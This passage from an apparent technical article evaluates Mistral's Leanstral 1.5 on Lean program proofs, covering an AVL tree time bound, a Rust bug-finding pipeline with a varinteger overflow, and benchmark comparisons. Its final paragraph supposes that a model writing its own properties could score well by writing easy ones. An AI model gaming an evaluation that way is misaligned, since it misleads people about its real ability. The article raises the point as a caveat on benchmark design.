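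Leanstral 1.5 proved that insertion and deletion in a tree of n items take O(log n) time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of n. The proof covers what Mistral calls a real implementation. The code counts its steps with TimeM, a monad (a way of chaining computations) that carries a running count along with each result.

CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, documents a monad of the same name, though Mistral does not say whether it used that version. In CSLib, a command called `tick` adds to the cost, and chaining two computations adds their costs:

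(m >>= f).time = m.time + (f m.ret).time

Here m is the first computation, `m.ret` is its result, and f is the computation that uses the result, so the cost of f can depend on what m returns. In an AVL tree, the code first inserts the item into a subtree and then rotates or not depending on the new subtree's height. A proof of the time bound therefore has to cover every rebalancing case, which is why Mistral describes the case analysis as exhaustive.

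For insertion, Leanstral proved a bound of 48 steps per unit of height plus a constant. Mistral gives no value for the constant, here called c, but the structure of the argument is a standard induction:

1. Inserting into an empty tree costs at most c.
2. In a tree of height h, the code compares the new item with the root and moves into one subtree, whose height is at most h − 1. Assume that the insertion there costs at most 48(h − 1) + c.
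3. If the comparison, the rebalancing and the other work at the root cost at most 48 steps, the total is at most 48(h − 1) + c + 48, which equals 48h + c.

The remaining step is to relate height to the number of items. Let N(h) be the fewest nodes in an AVL tree of height h, where a single node has height 0. The smallest such tree has a root, one subtree of height h − 1 and one of height h − 2, so

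N(h) = 1 + N(h − 1) + N(h − 2)

which gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and so on. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois (2025) simplify this to N(h) > 2N(h − 2). The minimum size at least doubles whenever the height grows by two, so n is at least 2^(h/2) and h is at most 2 log₂ n. The cost of an insertion is then at most 96 log₂ n + c.

For a million items, this limits the height to 39 and the number of steps to 1,872 plus c. The exact recurrence gives lower limits. A tree of height 28 needs at least 1,346,268 nodes, so the height is at most 27 and the number of steps is at most 1,296 plus c.

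The theorem is meaningful only if the code counts its steps correctly. According to CSLib, Lean does not check the time annotations against the number of steps the code actually takes. If a programmer forgets to count a rotation, Lean will accept a bound that is too low. Anyone relying on the AVL result would have to read the code and check where it counts a step.

Leanstral completed the proof over 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions, which is good evidence that it can work coherently through a long program proof. But this is one success, and Mistral does not report how many attempts came before it or whether other models could do the same.

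### Searching 57 Rust repositories

In the AVL case, the goal was clear from the start. For its second case study, Mistral built a pipeline in which Leanstral also had to decide what to prove:

1. Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. Leanstral reads the code, infers what the programmer intended and writes properties that the code should have.
3. Leanstral makes up to four attempts to prove each property.
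4. If all four fail, it makes up to four attempts to prove the negation.

The last step distinguishes false properties from ones that are hard to prove. A failed proof attempt is weak evidence of a bug, since the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists, but a proof of the negation shows that the translated code violates the property. If the property is supposed to hold for every input, one counterexample is enough to prove the negation.

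Across 57 repositories, the pipeline flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, and nobody had reported five of those on GitHub. The yield was

11 / 47 ≈ 23%

so a developer would have to examine about four flags for each real bug and about nine for each new one. The sample is small. If the flags were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the yield would run from about 14% to 37%.

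Mistral does not explain the other 36 flags. If Lean accepted a proof of each negation and the translation was correct, the properties must have been wrong. The usual cause would be a missing precondition. Suppose a function divides a total by the number of items, and the rest of the program never calls it with an empty list. Leanstral might infer that the function succeeds for every list and then correctly disprove this with an empty one, even though the program has no bug.

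People make similar mistakes when they write specifications by hand. Symbolic Software (2026) found one in libcrux, a cryptographic library. The company was a party to a dispute over the library, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The encryption standard FIPS 203 defines a decompression step that multiplies y by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. Adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down has the same effect:

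⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

For d = 4 and y = 1, this is 3,337/16 rounded down, or 208. Instead of 8, the specification added 1,664, the correct amount for the matching compression step, and so gave 4,993/16 rounded down, or 312. The Rust code correctly returned 208. A prover comparing the two would have found a real mismatch and flagged correct code.

Inferring properties from the code can also hide bugs. If a programmer writes 12 where the design calls for 10, a model that sees only the code may state and prove a property that uses 12. Mistral does not report how many properties Leanstral wrote, proved, or could neither prove nor disprove, so the share of bugs the search missed is unknown.

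### An overflow in varinteger

Mistral describes one of the bugs in detail. It is in datrs' *varinteger*, a small Rust library for storing integers in a variable number of bytes. The library's documentation, *Crate varinteger*, lists a function that decodes bytes into a signed 64-bit integer.

This kind of storage works best for small unsigned numbers, so libraries first convert signed numbers to unsigned ones. In a common scheme called zigzag encoding, which dominictarr, in *signed-varint*, describes for a JavaScript package, positive numbers become even and negative numbers become odd:

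| Signed number | Stored as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 |

A program can decode an odd value v by calculating −(v + 1)/2. For v = 3, this gives −4/2 = −2. The last row contains the smallest signed 64-bit integer, −2⁶³, and the largest unsigned one, 2⁶⁴ − 1. When v is 2⁶⁴ − 1, v + 1 is 2⁶⁴, which needs 65 bits.

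A Rust debug build, which developers use for testing, detects the overflow and crashes. A release build normally doesn't check for overflow, so the sum wraps around to 0. If the function then halves and negates the sum as in the formula, it returns 0 instead of −2⁶³ with no error message, which Mistral describes as silent corruption.

In Lean, the Aeneas version of the addition returns a failure for this one input. The largest integer is therefore a counterexample to the property that decoding always succeeds. One fix is to calculate −1 − (v − 1)/2, which gives the same answer for every odd v without exceeding the range of 64-bit integers.

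Mistral describes the overflow as an edge case that testing and fuzzing would typically miss. A test that picks 64-bit values uniformly at random would almost always miss it, since each pick has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being the value that triggers it. But careful testers try the largest value of a type early, and many testing tools try such values automatically. The example shows that the pipeline works from start to finish. Showing that it finds bugs other methods miss would require running a fuzzer, or having a general-purpose model read the source, on the same 57 repositories.

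### Results on program-verification benchmarks

Other groups have measured how well provers prove properties of programs. VERINA has 189 tasks that supply a program and its specification, and AlgoVeri has 77 classical algorithms. NTP4VC has 600 verification conditions. These are logical statements derived from a program, and proving all of a program's conditions shows that it meets its specification. The table shows results for Eureka and EasyProver, which run general-purpose models, and for three earlier baselines that Ganguly and colleagues collected.

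| System | VERINA (189) | AlgoVeri (77) | NTP4VC (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 188 proved, 1 refuted | 77 proved | 585 proved, 9 refuted |
| EasyProver | 189 proved or refuted | 77 proved or refuted | 588 proved, 9 refuted |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 68.8% | 62.3% | – |
| Best earlier mathematics prover on each test | 24.3% | 23.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 128 attempts | 10.6% | 11.7% | – |
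| Leanstral 1.5 | – | – | – |

Eureka's AlgoVeri result is stronger than it looks, because its agent wrote each program as well as the proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover received programs written by another model. Eureka cost an average of 6 cents per task on VERINA, 9 cents on AlgoVeri and 10 cents on NTP4VC, including failed attempts.

The one VERINA statement that Eureka refuted is missing a precondition that its theorem needs. The same kind of fault probably caused many of Mistral's false alarms.

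These results give mixed hints about how well Leanstral would do on program proofs. Earlier provers trained for mathematics did poorly on code, while Goedel-Code-Prover, trained to break program proofs into lemmas, did far better despite its small size. Program proofs also use different techniques. Ganguly and colleagues found the tactic `cases`, which splits a proof into cases, about 16 times as often in Eureka's code proofs as in its mathematics proofs. On the other hand, every agent in their comparison that revised its proofs using Lean's feedback proved at least 84.7% of VERINA. Leanstral also works this way, but that doesn't establish how it would score.

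VERINA, AlgoVeri and NTP4VC are now too easy to show differences between the best systems, so EasyProver's developers built a harder test called AEGIS. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, one agent writes Rust solutions to problems from the programming site LeetCode, Aeneas translates them, and another agent writes properties for a separate prover to prove or disprove. This makes AEGIS the published benchmark most similar to Mistral's bug search.

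EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which spell out what a function requires and guarantees. Its success rate fell from 66.7% on easy LeetCode problems to 37.6% on hard ones. Some of the unresolved statements may be false, so its success rate on the provable ones could be higher.

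One of the proved theorems makes a modest claim but took a lot of work to prove. It concerns a 67-line Rust program that sorts the numbers in even positions upwards and those in odd positions downwards. The theorem states only that the program finishes without failing and returns a list of the original length, not that the numbers are sorted correctly. Aeneas turned the program into 281 lines of Lean with six loops, and the finished proof file has 336 lines. The proof shows, for instance, that after i positions the program has put (i + 1)/2 numbers in one list and i/2 in the other, both rounded down. EasyProver could not prove within the limit that a merge sort of similar length, with eight loops, always finishes without failing.

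If a frontier model in a strong harness leaves almost half of such statements open, Leanstral probably left many properties undecided after four attempts to prove each one and four to prove its negation. Those failures would have let bugs go unnoticed, but they would not have added false alarms, because flagging a bug seems to require a proof of the negation.

### The March model's demonstrations

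Mistral also showed the March model working on code, but on different tasks. In one, Mistral gave it a forum question about a script that had stopped compiling in a new version of Lean, 4.29.0-rc6. The script used `def` to define `T2` as another name for a list of true-or-false values. The tactic `rw` no longer expanded that name to its definition, so it could not find the pattern it was supposed to rewrite. The model reproduced the failure in test code and replaced `def` with `abbrev`, which creates a name that Lean expands automatically.

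In the other demonstration, the March model translated definitions of a small teaching language with assignments, conditions and loops into Lean from Rocq, another proof assistant. The model also received the Rocq statement, without a proof, of a theorem that if the variable X holds n, a command adding 2 to X leaves n + 2 in X. It translated the statement and proved it in a few lines. The command is a single assignment, so the proof needs neither induction nor a loop invariant.

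The AVL proof is much harder than that theorem, but the March model may have been able to do more than its demonstration required. The March model's translation is also small compared with later work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one expert, directing parallel AI agents, moved the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction.

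A sample of AEGIS statements would be better for directly comparing the two Leanstral models than a repeat of the bug search. There, each model would write its own properties and could score well by writing easy ones.
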